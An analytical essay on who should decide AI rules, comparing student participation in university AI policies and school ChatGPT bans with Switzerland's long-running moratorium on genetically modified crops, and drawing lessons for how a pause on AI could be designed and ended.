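People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* (2026) describes six universities that let students help make the rules on AI. Helping to make rules is a weaker form of power than being "in charge", the phrase used for the students in the headline. On Arnstein's ladder, it could be anything from consultation to partnership, depending on whether the university could overrule the students.

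| | School districts | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rule | District authorities | Universities, with students' help |
| What it restricts | Student use of generative AI | Depends on the university's rules |
| Published measure of acceptance or compliance | None apparent | None apparent |

Even if compliance figures existed, comparing the two groups would not show the effect of participation. If university students complied more, it could be because they are adults or because the rules they helped write were less strict than a ban. A fair test would give similar courses the same rule, let students help write it in half of them, and compare how many students in each half admitted in an anonymous survey to breaking it.

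Enforcement is difficult in both places. New York blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but reversed the policy about four months later. Under such a block, students can still use ChatGPT on a phone with its own connection, or for homework. Schools therefore depend more on voluntary compliance than a regulator does when it can inspect a few large data centres, so schools have more reason to care whether students think the rule is fair.

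Research on student cheating gives some reason to think participation helps. In the early 1990s, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 American colleges. Students reported less cheating at colleges with honour codes, which often give students a role in enforcing the rules. They also reported less where students understood and accepted the rules. But cheating was most strongly linked to what students believed their peers were doing, and colleges with honour codes may attract different students. Participation might work partly by convincing students that others will follow the rules. AI companies need similar assurance from one another.

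The workplace smoking ban that Greenberg studied is another reasonable guide to school bans on AI. A school, like an employer, can explain a restriction to the people it affects and treat them courteously. Students who rely on AI most would presumably benefit most from this, as heavy smokers did, though they might still use AI at home.

### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

Switzerland has paused the use of a technology by popular vote. On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and a majority in every canton approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The government and parliament had advised them to reject it. The moratorium still allowed research and, with authorisation, imports of genetically modified food and animal feed.

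The moratorium was originally set for five years, but Parliament has extended it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2030, by which time it will have lasted 25 years. Lawmakers justified the first extension partly by the need to wait for the results of a national research programme on the risks and benefits. In 2012 the programme reported finding no particular danger to health or the environment, and Parliament extended the moratorium again a few months later.

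Farmers mostly did not lose out from the moratorium. The Swiss Farmers' Union supported it in 2005, and many farmers saw a commercial advantage in selling food free of genetic modification. More recently, some farming and retail organisations have pushed for newer gene-edited crops to be treated separately, and in 2025 the government proposed a law that would allow some of them under conditions.

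Many researchers had opposed the moratorium, fearing that it would damage Swiss science even though it exempted research. They continued their field trials, but in 2008 activists destroyed part of a trial of modified wheat near Zurich. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues later calculated that for every euro spent on research in such trials, security cost another 78 cents. Opponents of genetic modification had won most of what they wanted in the vote, but a few evidently did not accept the exemption for research.

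Industry had also campaigned against the moratorium, but Switzerland is a small market. Syngenta, a seed company based in Basel, could keep selling modified seeds abroad. A frontier AI company would have no such alternative under an effective global pause.

After losing the vote, opponents of the moratorium seem to have accepted it, or at least tolerated it. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures are enough to force a referendum on a new law, but nobody forced one on the extensions. Opponents may have come to accept the original result, expected to lose again, or decided that the Swiss market was not worth a campaign. The last explanation is quite likely because the moratorium cost little.

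The Swiss case also suggests that people asked to accept a temporary pause on AI have good reason to ask how it would end. Reassuring research did not end the Swiss moratorium, because the law did not specify which findings would be enough. An AI company would fight a six-month pause much harder if it expected the pause to last for decades than if it expected it to end on time. The pause's designers could specify in advance which safety tests would end it, and require a new public vote for any extension.
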